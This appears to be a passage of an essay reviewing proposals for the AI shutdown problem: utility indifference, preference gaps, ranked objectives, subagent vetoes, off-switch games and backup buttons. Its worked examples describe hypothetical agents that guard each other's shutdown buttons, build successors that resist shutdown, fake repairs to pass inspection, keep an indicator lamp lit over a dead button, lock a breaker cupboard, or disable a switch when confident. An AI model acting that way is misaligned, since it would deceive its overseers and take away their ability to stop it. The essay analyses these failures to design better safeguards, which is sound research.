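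Copies may also lose their neutrality without anyone intending it. The language models that Cullen and colleagues trained with a conventional reward showed almost no neutrality. But those models hadn't first learned to be neutral, so the result doesn't show how quickly the gaps would fade. Still, an agent that trained its copies to build faster could end up with copies that have preferences about how long they run.

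A reader of the paper asked Thornley how to stop an agent from preferring to create agents that resist shutdown. Thornley conceded that it is hard to make sure agents always prefer to create shutdownable ones, but added that a neutral agent won't give anything up to hide what it is building, so people will probably notice. Another reader pointed out that an agent might hide things to avoid obstacles other than shutdown. It might hide an attack drone, for example, so that nobody shoots it down. Thornley replied that hiding the drone would help only if people were likely to fight it but leave the agent running, which he finds implausible.

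This reply works for a drone that is useful only while its maker is running. It is less convincing for an independent successor, like the one in Greenblatt's paperclip example, which people would still have to fight after switching off its maker.

Even exact copies may cause trouble, because POST concerns an agent's own shutdown. If every copy has its own button, the shutdown of one is a loss of useful equipment to the others. Suppose a copy does 5 units of work before its own early shutdown and 12 before a late one if its partner keeps running, but only 2 and 6 if the foreman switches the partner off. He has a 50% chance of doing so, and the copy can give up 1 unit of work to reduce this to 5%. Guarding the partner raises the copy's expected output from 3.5 to 3.85 units if its own shutdown is early, and from 9 to 10.7 if it is late.

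Neutrality implies that the copy will reliably stop anyone from pressing its partner's shutdown button, and the partner has the same reason to protect the copy's. The foreman may therefore be unable to switch off either, even though each is neutral about its own shutdown. Designers could remove the motive by using a single signal that stops every copy at once and training the agents to be neutral about that signal. A copy's partner would then always run for as long as the copy did, so the copy would gain nothing by protecting its partner at any given trajectory length.

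### Treating successors as a separate problem

In *Simplifying Corrigibility*, Hudson proposes taking new agents out of the definition of corrigibility. He keeps only one of the five requirements from 2015, that the agent should not try to prevent its own shutdown. He calls this requirement "anti-natural", meaning that designers can't easily express it as a ranking of final outcomes. They can express an aversion to dangerous successors that way, so he thinks they should add that aversion to the agent's goals.

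He compares creating an agent that resists shutdown to steering an asteroid 1,000 kilometres wide into the Earth, or starting a nuclear war. All three would be disastrous because nobody could undo them. He therefore proposes making the agent favour outcomes that have little impact and are easy to reverse, which would discourage all such acts. Researchers call this problem safe exploration.

The proposal fits well with preference gaps, and Hudson says that Thornley's approach would become more promising if someone solved safe exploration separately. POST allows the agent to dislike irreversible change. Suppose the agent values later output, and a disobedient successor would add 5 units to its total at every trajectory length but take 1 unit to train. A penalty of more than 4 units would stop the agent from building it. Like the bonus for repairing the button, the penalty wouldn't also have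 to outweigh the value of a longer life.

A penalty built into normal utility could also help utility indifference, which Hudson notes Soares and colleagues rejected largely because of new agents. The penalty would apply before any press of the shutdown button, so the correcting term wouldn't cancel it.

But he had no method ready and knew of almost nobody working on one. One reader asked how anyone could look at the universe in a hundred years and tell whether an AI had manipulated somebody in 2032. Hudson replied that the right tools don't yet exist. He hoped that once they did, a cautious agent would give people time to build a fully aligned agent.

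New agents raise a similar difficulty. A new agent that ignores its shutdown button may have very little impact until somebody wants to stop it, so a general preference for low impact could easily fail to rule it out. To rule it out from the start, designers would have to count the loss of people's ability to stop the agent as a harm in itself. They would then need to specify what it means for a new agent to obey shutdown, which is the requirement Hudson wanted to set aside.

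## Ways to make an agent look after the button, and their costs

Neither utility indifference nor preference gaps reliably motivate an agent to maintain its shutdown button. Designers who want the button maintained have to add a motive, build a different kind of agent, or leave the maintenance to people.

### Training repair as a goal

Thornley expects that designers would have to train agents to value repairing the button for its own sake. His theorems about why agents interfere with their buttons don't rule this out. Thorstad points out that the theorems assume an agent cares only about the resulting lotteries, not about whether anyone has manipulated its button, and that some natural responses reject this assumption. An agent with a repair goal violates it, because the agent can prefer a mended button to a broken one even if the work done and the shutdown times are identical.

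The hard part is getting the agent to learn the goal. *The Shutdown Problem* explains how training an agent never to interfere with its button could fail. The agent might learn separate aversions to the methods its trainers punished, then discover a new method it has no objection to. Training an agent to repair the button could fail in the same way. An agent trained on cut cables and flat batteries might learn to splice cables and change batteries but ignore a corroded relay.

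A repair goal may still be easier to teach than an aversion to resisting shutdown. Thornley argues that such an aversion is complicated because what counts as resistance depends on what people prefer. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user is resistance, but avoiding it by satisfying the user isn't. Whether the button would stop the agent is closer to a physical fact, and people can test it by pressing the button. But they can't test every repair, and an agent that could predict the tests might do only the tested repairs properly.

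A cable with ten wires illustrates why Thornley expects preference gaps to make the goal easier to instil. Suppose the button works properly only when all ten wires are connected. With fewer, the cable carries one press in ten, like the damaged cable in the earlier example. Connecting each wire takes the site agent 0.1 units of work. An inspector looks at the finished repair, and the agent values a repair that passes at 3 units. The agent could stop at nine wires and hope that the inspector doesn't notice.

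| Option | Early total | Late total | Chance of early shutdown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the cable broken | 2 | 6 | 5% | 5.8 |
| Connect ten wires | 4 | 8 | 50% | 6 |
| Connect nine and pass inspection | 4.1 | 8.1 | 5% | 7.9 |

An agent that maximises its expected total gains 1.9 units by leaving out a wire: 0.1 from the work it saves and 1.8 from the longer life it can expect. It loses the 3 units if the inspector notices, so it connects all ten wires only if he catches more than 63% of missing wires. A neutral agent ignores the longer life and gains only 0.1, so it connects all ten if he catches more than about 3%. It has no reason to keep the button broken, but it would connect only nine wires to save work if nobody ever inspected the cable.

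Thornley compares the neutral agent with a maximiser, but an indifferent agent would do just as well here. The indifferent agent looks only at the late totals, 8 and 8.1, so it also gains 0.1 from leaving out a wire, and the same inspector would deter it. An agent that doesn't care when shutdown comes has no motive for faking, and both designs produce such an agent as long as the foreman's decision to press the button doesn't depend on how the work is going. Thornley's remaining advantage is his training method.

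Designers could also ask the agent only to report a fault, which is enough under the 2015 definition of corrigibility. If a message to the foreman takes 0.01 units, a neutral agent needs to value reporting at only slightly more than 0.01. A maximiser that expected him to mend the cable would need to value reporting at more than 1.81, because the repair would lower its expected total from 5.8 to 4 and the message would take another 0.01. A weak and imperfectly learned goal might therefore make a neutral agent report faults, even if it wasn't enough to make the agent repair them.

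### Paying for repairs or for a working button

Designers also have to decide exactly what the agent should value. If it values the act of repair, which is the obvious choice, it can have a reason to break the button first.

Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 1.5 units, at every trajectory length, for a repair that takes 1 unit. It can also break a working cable in a few minutes, which takes 0.2 units. The table compares this repair bonus with a bonus of 1.5 units for having a working cable when somebody inspects it at noon. Each pair of numbers gives the early total, then the late one.

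| State of the cable | Option | Bonus for a repair | Bonus for a working cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | Carry on | 2 / 6 | 2 / 6 |
| Broken | Repair it | 2.5 / 6.5 | 2.5 / 6.5 |
| Working | Leave it alone | 2 / 6 | 3.5 / 7.5 |
| Working | Break it, then repair it | 2.3 / 6.3 | 2.3 / 6.3 |
| Working | Salvage the copper | 3 / 7 | 3 / 7 |

Either bonus makes repair better at both lengths, so a neutral agent reliably mends a broken cable. But the bonus for a repair also makes it worthwhile to break a working cable and then mend it. A bonus between 1 and 1.2 would avoid this, because it would be more than the work of mending the cable but less than the work of breaking and mending it. Designers could rarely be that precise, since different faults take different amounts of work to mend.

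A bonus for repairs also discourages prevention. Each breakdown brings the agent a net gain of 0.5 units, so it would leave the cable uncovered before a storm even if covering it took no work.

The bonus for a working cable avoids both problems. The agent loses by breaking the cable, has a reason to protect it from storms, and no longer salvages the copper. But the agent will give up no more than the bonus to keep the button working, so it would still pull the cable out if the copper were worth more than 1.5 units, and it wouldn't make a repair that used more than 1.5 units.

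A large bonus would make difficult repairs worthwhile, but it would also cause the excessive checking that Soares and colleagues warned about. With a bonus of 1.5, finding and mending a fault gains the agent a net 0.5 units. If a check takes 0.01 units, the agent checks only when it thinks the chance of a fault is more than 2%. With a bonus of 10,001, it would check whenever the chance exceeded one in a million. No agent could stay that sure of a cable for long, so it would check again almost as soon as it had finished. A moderate bonus keeps checking within reason but leaves some faults unrepaired.

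Designers might prefer to judge the button by results and penalise the agent whenever the foreman presses it and nothing happens. This would be a mistake. In the earlier example, the foreman has a 50% chance of pressing early and a damaged cable loses nine presses in ten. About 47% of the lives that end late would then include an early press that failed. With a penalty of 5 units for each failed press, the late total falls from 6 to about 3.6, and an agent that gives both lengths equal weight has three main options:

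- Carrying on gives 2 and 3.6, for a sum of 5.6.
- Repairing the cable gives 1 and 5, for a sum of 6.
- Spending half a unit on keeping the foreman away from the button gives 1.5 and about 5.5, for a sum of about 7.

An agent penalized for failed presses would keep the person away from the button, since a press that never happens can't fail. Rewarding successful presses wouldn't help either. In any trajectory that ends with a shutdown signal, the signal must have arrived, so the agent would get the same reward whatever it had done to the cable. The reward has to depend on the condition of the cable.

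The same bonus works for an indifferent agent if designers put it in normal utility. The agent then expects 6 − 1 + 1.5 = 6.5 units from mending the cable and 6 from leaving it, so it mends the cable. If designers put the bonus in shutdown utility, the correcting term cancels it, so the agent compares 5 with 6 and leaves the cable broken. In the crane software example, an indifferent agent that expects 99 units of normal utility with a stop function and 100 without will write the function if normal utility includes a bonus of more than 1 for having it.

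This leaves unresolved the conflict between preserving shutdown and otherwise maximising normal utility. By changing what normal utility measures, designers have decided how much work the agent should give up to preserve shutdown. But the change is small and requires no new way of combining the two functions. On this point, utility indifference and preference gaps are equally easy to fix.

Soares and colleagues object to penalties because an agent with something to gain will look for ways around them. This objection is weaker for an agent that doesn't care when it is shut down, because the bonus for maintaining the button only has to outweigh the effort it takes.

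It doesn't disappear, though. If the noon inspection consists of looking at an indicator lamp, and the agent can wire the lamp to stay lit for 0.1 units, its totals are 3.4 and 7.4, compared with 2.5 and 6.5 if it repairs the button. The agent isn't trying to avoid shutdown, but the foreman still ends up with a dead button, and the lit lamp now leads him to think it works.

### Ranking the switch above the task

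A bonus can be too small. Nayebi avoids this by ranking an agent's objectives so that no amount of success at its task can make up for a failure on safety. From most to least important, the objectives are to wait for human approval, preserve access to the off switch, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five separate scores, one for each objective, with weights far enough apart to maintain the ranking.

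For switch access, the agent compares the predicted probability that the switch will work after a proposed action with the probability that it will work if the agent does nothing at that step. The score is minus the absolute difference between the two. If cutting a working cable would leave only one press in ten getting through, the probability falls from 1 to 0.1 and the score is −0.9. The score is the same if the agent pulls the cable out for its copper, however valuable the copper is. This protects the switch better than utility indifference or preference gaps do, because agents of either kind would salvage the cable for a hundredth of a unit.

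But mending the cable raises the probability from 0.1 to 1, which also scores −0.9, so the agent avoids repair as strongly as sabotage. If a cable is failing by itself, doing nothing scores 0 and protecting the cable scores less. The foreman could approve a repair, but the agent has no reason to propose one because any action that leaves the cable alone ranks higher.

Nayebi designed the score to preserve access to the switch without rewarding the agent for maximising that access. He also suggests that the score for irreversible effects could penalise the agent for raising or lowering the chance that somebody turns it off. He notes that this measure brings no penalty if people already can't reach the switch, because the agent has changed nothing. Nayebi's agent keeps its influence on shutdown, including any repair of the switch, to a minimum, like an agent that won't give anything up to make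 its life longer or shorter.

Penalising only reductions in access would remove the objection to repair, but the agent would then neglect the cable whenever mending it took time from the task. Designers could instead compare each prediction with a switch that works perfectly. The agent would then mend the cable, but the ranking would bring back the checking problem. If the switch had 10,000 times the weight of the task, a check that reduced task value by 0.01 units would be worth making whenever it raised the chance of a working switch by more than one in a million.

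Nayebi's design protects the agent's own code and its successors better than it protects the shutdown of the machines the agent runs. The agent is discouraged from rewriting its five objectives or their weights, because one measure of irreversible change is whether these have stayed the same. In his model, any agent it creates inherits the same objectives. The machines have less protection because the switch counts as working if the agent itself turns off, even if the cranes it runs keep moving.

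People have to approve every action, which would be slow on a building site. The guarantee for tasks with many steps also requires the agent to be extremely short-sighted. The agent multiplies the value of each further step by a discount factor γ. The theorem assumes that each of three safety margins is greater than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the largest possible task score. One of those margins is smaller than the fourth weight, while the sum is more than four times that weight, so the assumption can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent that values each step at less than a ninth of the one before would have little reason to lay foundations, because their benefit comes many steps later.

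*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* also uses a ranking, in which an instruction to shut down has absolute priority over the agent's other work, much as a developer might rank system instructions above a user's requests. Whether a person prefers shutdown depends on the instruction she has just given. This idea is simple but, according to the paper, hard to learn from data about her preferences. The priority applies only to instructions the agent receives, so if the cable is dead and the foreman's instruction never arrives, the agent has nothing to put ahead of its task.

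Wentworth and Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* gives each competing goal a veto instead of ranking the goals. The AI contains two subagents. One pursues normal utility and plans as if nobody will press the button, whatever happens, while the other pursues shutdown utility and plans as if somebody will. If they don't agree on an action, the AI takes a default action, such as doing nothing. Each subagent is sure its prediction about the button is right, so they agree to give control to whichever turns out to be correct.

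This arrangement protects the shutdown response. The subagent that expects a press would veto crane software without a stop function if a later shutdown would then go worse than under the default action. The arrangement doesn't protect the cable, because one subagent thinks nobody will press the button and the other thinks the press will count even if the button is gone. A reader pointed out that the subagent that expects a press therefore wouldn't veto removing the button, and the reply confirmed this. According to the post, the design isn't meant to make the AI maintain its button or protect the people who operate it.

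It lists other problems too. A subagent might break out of the arrangement instead of bargaining, and designers would have to decide how much influence each subagent should have. Designers would also need a default action that was harmless but worse for both subagents than what they could agree on. Otherwise, the shutdown subagent might be content to veto everything. One reader worried that it would veto every long-term investment because it always expected to shut down before the investment paid off. The reply was that this depends on how designers define shutdown utility. Another reader noted that the AI would bet as if people had no influence over the button, so it could lose money to anyone who knew that they did.

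### Leaving the agent unsure what people want

In all these designs, the agent already knows its goals, and designers have to make it care about the button as well. An agent that is unsure of its goals can value the button for what it might learn from a press. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot has an action in mind. It can act at once and bypass its off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

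Suppose the site agent is deciding whether to knock down an old wall. It is 70% sure that the foreman wants the wall gone. Demolition is worth 10 units to him if he does and −10 if he doesn't. If the agent acts at once, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 units. If it waits and the foreman stops it whenever he wants to keep the wall, it expects 0.7 × 10 = 7 units. Having a button he can use is therefore worth 3 units to the agent.

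Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational person, and that it strictly prefers to defer if it thinks its action might be either good or bad. In their game, the robot can disable its switch but not repair one, though the same reasoning extends to repair. If the button were broken, the site agent would spend up to 3 units on mending it, even without a bonus for doing so. It would also write a stop function for its cranes if the expected harm to people outweighed the work, because it is trying to avoid harm to them.

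The motive depends on the foreman's choice carrying information. If he pressed the button at random, the agent could always do at least as well by acting on its own best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare that case to the 2015 results on indifference. An indifferent agent may know exactly why the foreman wants to press the button, but knowing this gives it no reason to let his signal through.

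As the agent becomes more confident, the button becomes less valuable to it. If p is the probability that the agent has correctly guessed what the foreman wants, and p is at least one half, a working button is worth 10(1 − p) units. If the foreman makes the wrong decision with probability e, the value falls to 10(1 − p − e).

| Agent's confidence | Value of the button if the foreman never errs | Error rate at which the button is worth nothing |
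|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 50% |
| 70% | 3 | 30% |
| 90% | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1% |

The agent wants a working button only if it thinks the foreman is less likely to be wrong than the agent itself. At 90% confidence and with a foreman who errs 30% of the time, the button is worth −2 to the agent. It would refuse even a free repair, and might give up as much as 2 units to disable a working button. This is sensible if the agent's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But people most need the button when an agent is confident and wrong, and such an agent would consider the foreman less reliable than itself.

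Their own treatment of human error is more realistic, since the person errs more often when less is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the value of its action follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's choices track what is good for them. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random.

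Keeping the agent very uncertain would strengthen its incentive to defer but make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Any uncertainty beyond that reduces the value it produces, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

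The agent must also be uncertain about what its goal should be. Soares and colleagues imagine designers who tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect it to respond if they express alarm. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is what matters.

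Even a perfectly rational person may not be enough if the AI knows things that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an AI that helps someone delete files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version its code was made for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these values for them both:

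| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, her best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the AI runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So an AI that shares her goals will bypass her half the time, even though she never makes a mistake.

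The AI would still have some reason to repair a broken switch. Without a working switch, it would have to decide alone and would average 0.5 units, so before seeing the code it would sacrifice up to 1.25 units for a repair. If it saw the code first, the switch would be worth 2.5 units with the newer code and nothing with the older. It might therefore neglect the switch when it planned to act without asking.

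In this example, the problem would be solved if the AI could tell her which code it had. She could then make every decision, and they would average 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything the AI knows, and never needs to defer if the AI knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information, giving the AI less, or letting them exchange a limited amount can each make the AI defer less often.

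A capable site agent would know far more than the foreman about most of its work and might not be able to explain all of it to him. The game also assumes that consulting him takes no time. According to Garber and colleagues, an earlier paper showed that the main results about the original game need this assumption. An agent therefore has the weakest motive for repair when it knows much more than its supervisors and consulting them is slow.

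### Leaving the maintenance to people

Thornley proposes dealing with accidental obstruction through standard safety engineering, by building several independent ways to shut the agent down. People could maintain these themselves, so the agent wouldn't need to care about any of them.

The benefit depends on how often people test the equipment. Suppose three buttons are on separate cables and each has a 2% chance of failing in any month. If people test and repair all three every month, the chance that none works just before a test is 0.02³, or eight in a million. If they test once a year, each button has about a 22% chance of having failed by then, and the chance that all three have failed is about 1%.

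These figures assume that the cables fail independently. If there were a 1% chance each month of a flood that ruined all three, monthly tests would leave a risk of about 1% instead of eight in a million. An agent that salvages copper could also destroy all three cables together.

People can discourage salvage by making the cables harder to reach. In the earlier example, salvage gains the agent 1 unit of work. A neutral or indifferent agent will leave the cable alone if opening its casing takes more than 1 unit. A maximiser also gains a longer life from salvage, which raises its expected total from 4 to 6.8, so the casing would have to take more than 2.8 units to open. The difference would be much greater if a long life were worth more. A neutral or indifferent agent also wouldn't give anything up to obstruct a test, as long as the foreman's decision to press didn't depend on how the work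 was going.

Extra equipment can also cover the other parts of the shutdown mechanism. A circuit breaker that cuts power to the whole site would stop the cranes even if their software had no stop function, and would stop an agent that had deleted its own shutdown code. But it wouldn't stop copies of the agent running elsewhere, and it would stop everything on the site at once, perhaps with a load in the air.

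If shutdown is defined as receiving a particular signal, cutting the power as a backup doesn't count as shutdown, and a neutral agent may try to prevent the power cut.

Suppose the agent expects never to receive a shutdown signal and can do 6 units of work, but there is a 50% chance that the foreman will cut the power after it has done 2. If it does nothing about this, it will do 4 units on average. If it spends 1 unit on locking the breaker cupboard, it will do 5. Both options have the same trajectory length, so it reliably locks the cupboard. An indifferent agent would do the same, because the correcting term compensates it only for what its designers count as a button press.

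Designers would therefore have to make the agent treat every backup as a form of shutdown. If a power cut ended the trajectory, locking the cupboard would lower the neutral agent's totals from 2 and 6 to 1 and 5, so the agent would leave it open. But the agent would then be equally unwilling to prepare for an ordinary power failure, such as by spending an hour connecting a generator before a storm.

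More buttons also mean more accidental stoppages. If each button has a 1% chance of going off by accident in a given month, three buttons will stop the site this way in about 3% of months. Tests also cost money, and each full test of a button interrupts the work. The foreman would be under pressure to test less often, especially if the agent had been behaving well and the button had worked every time.
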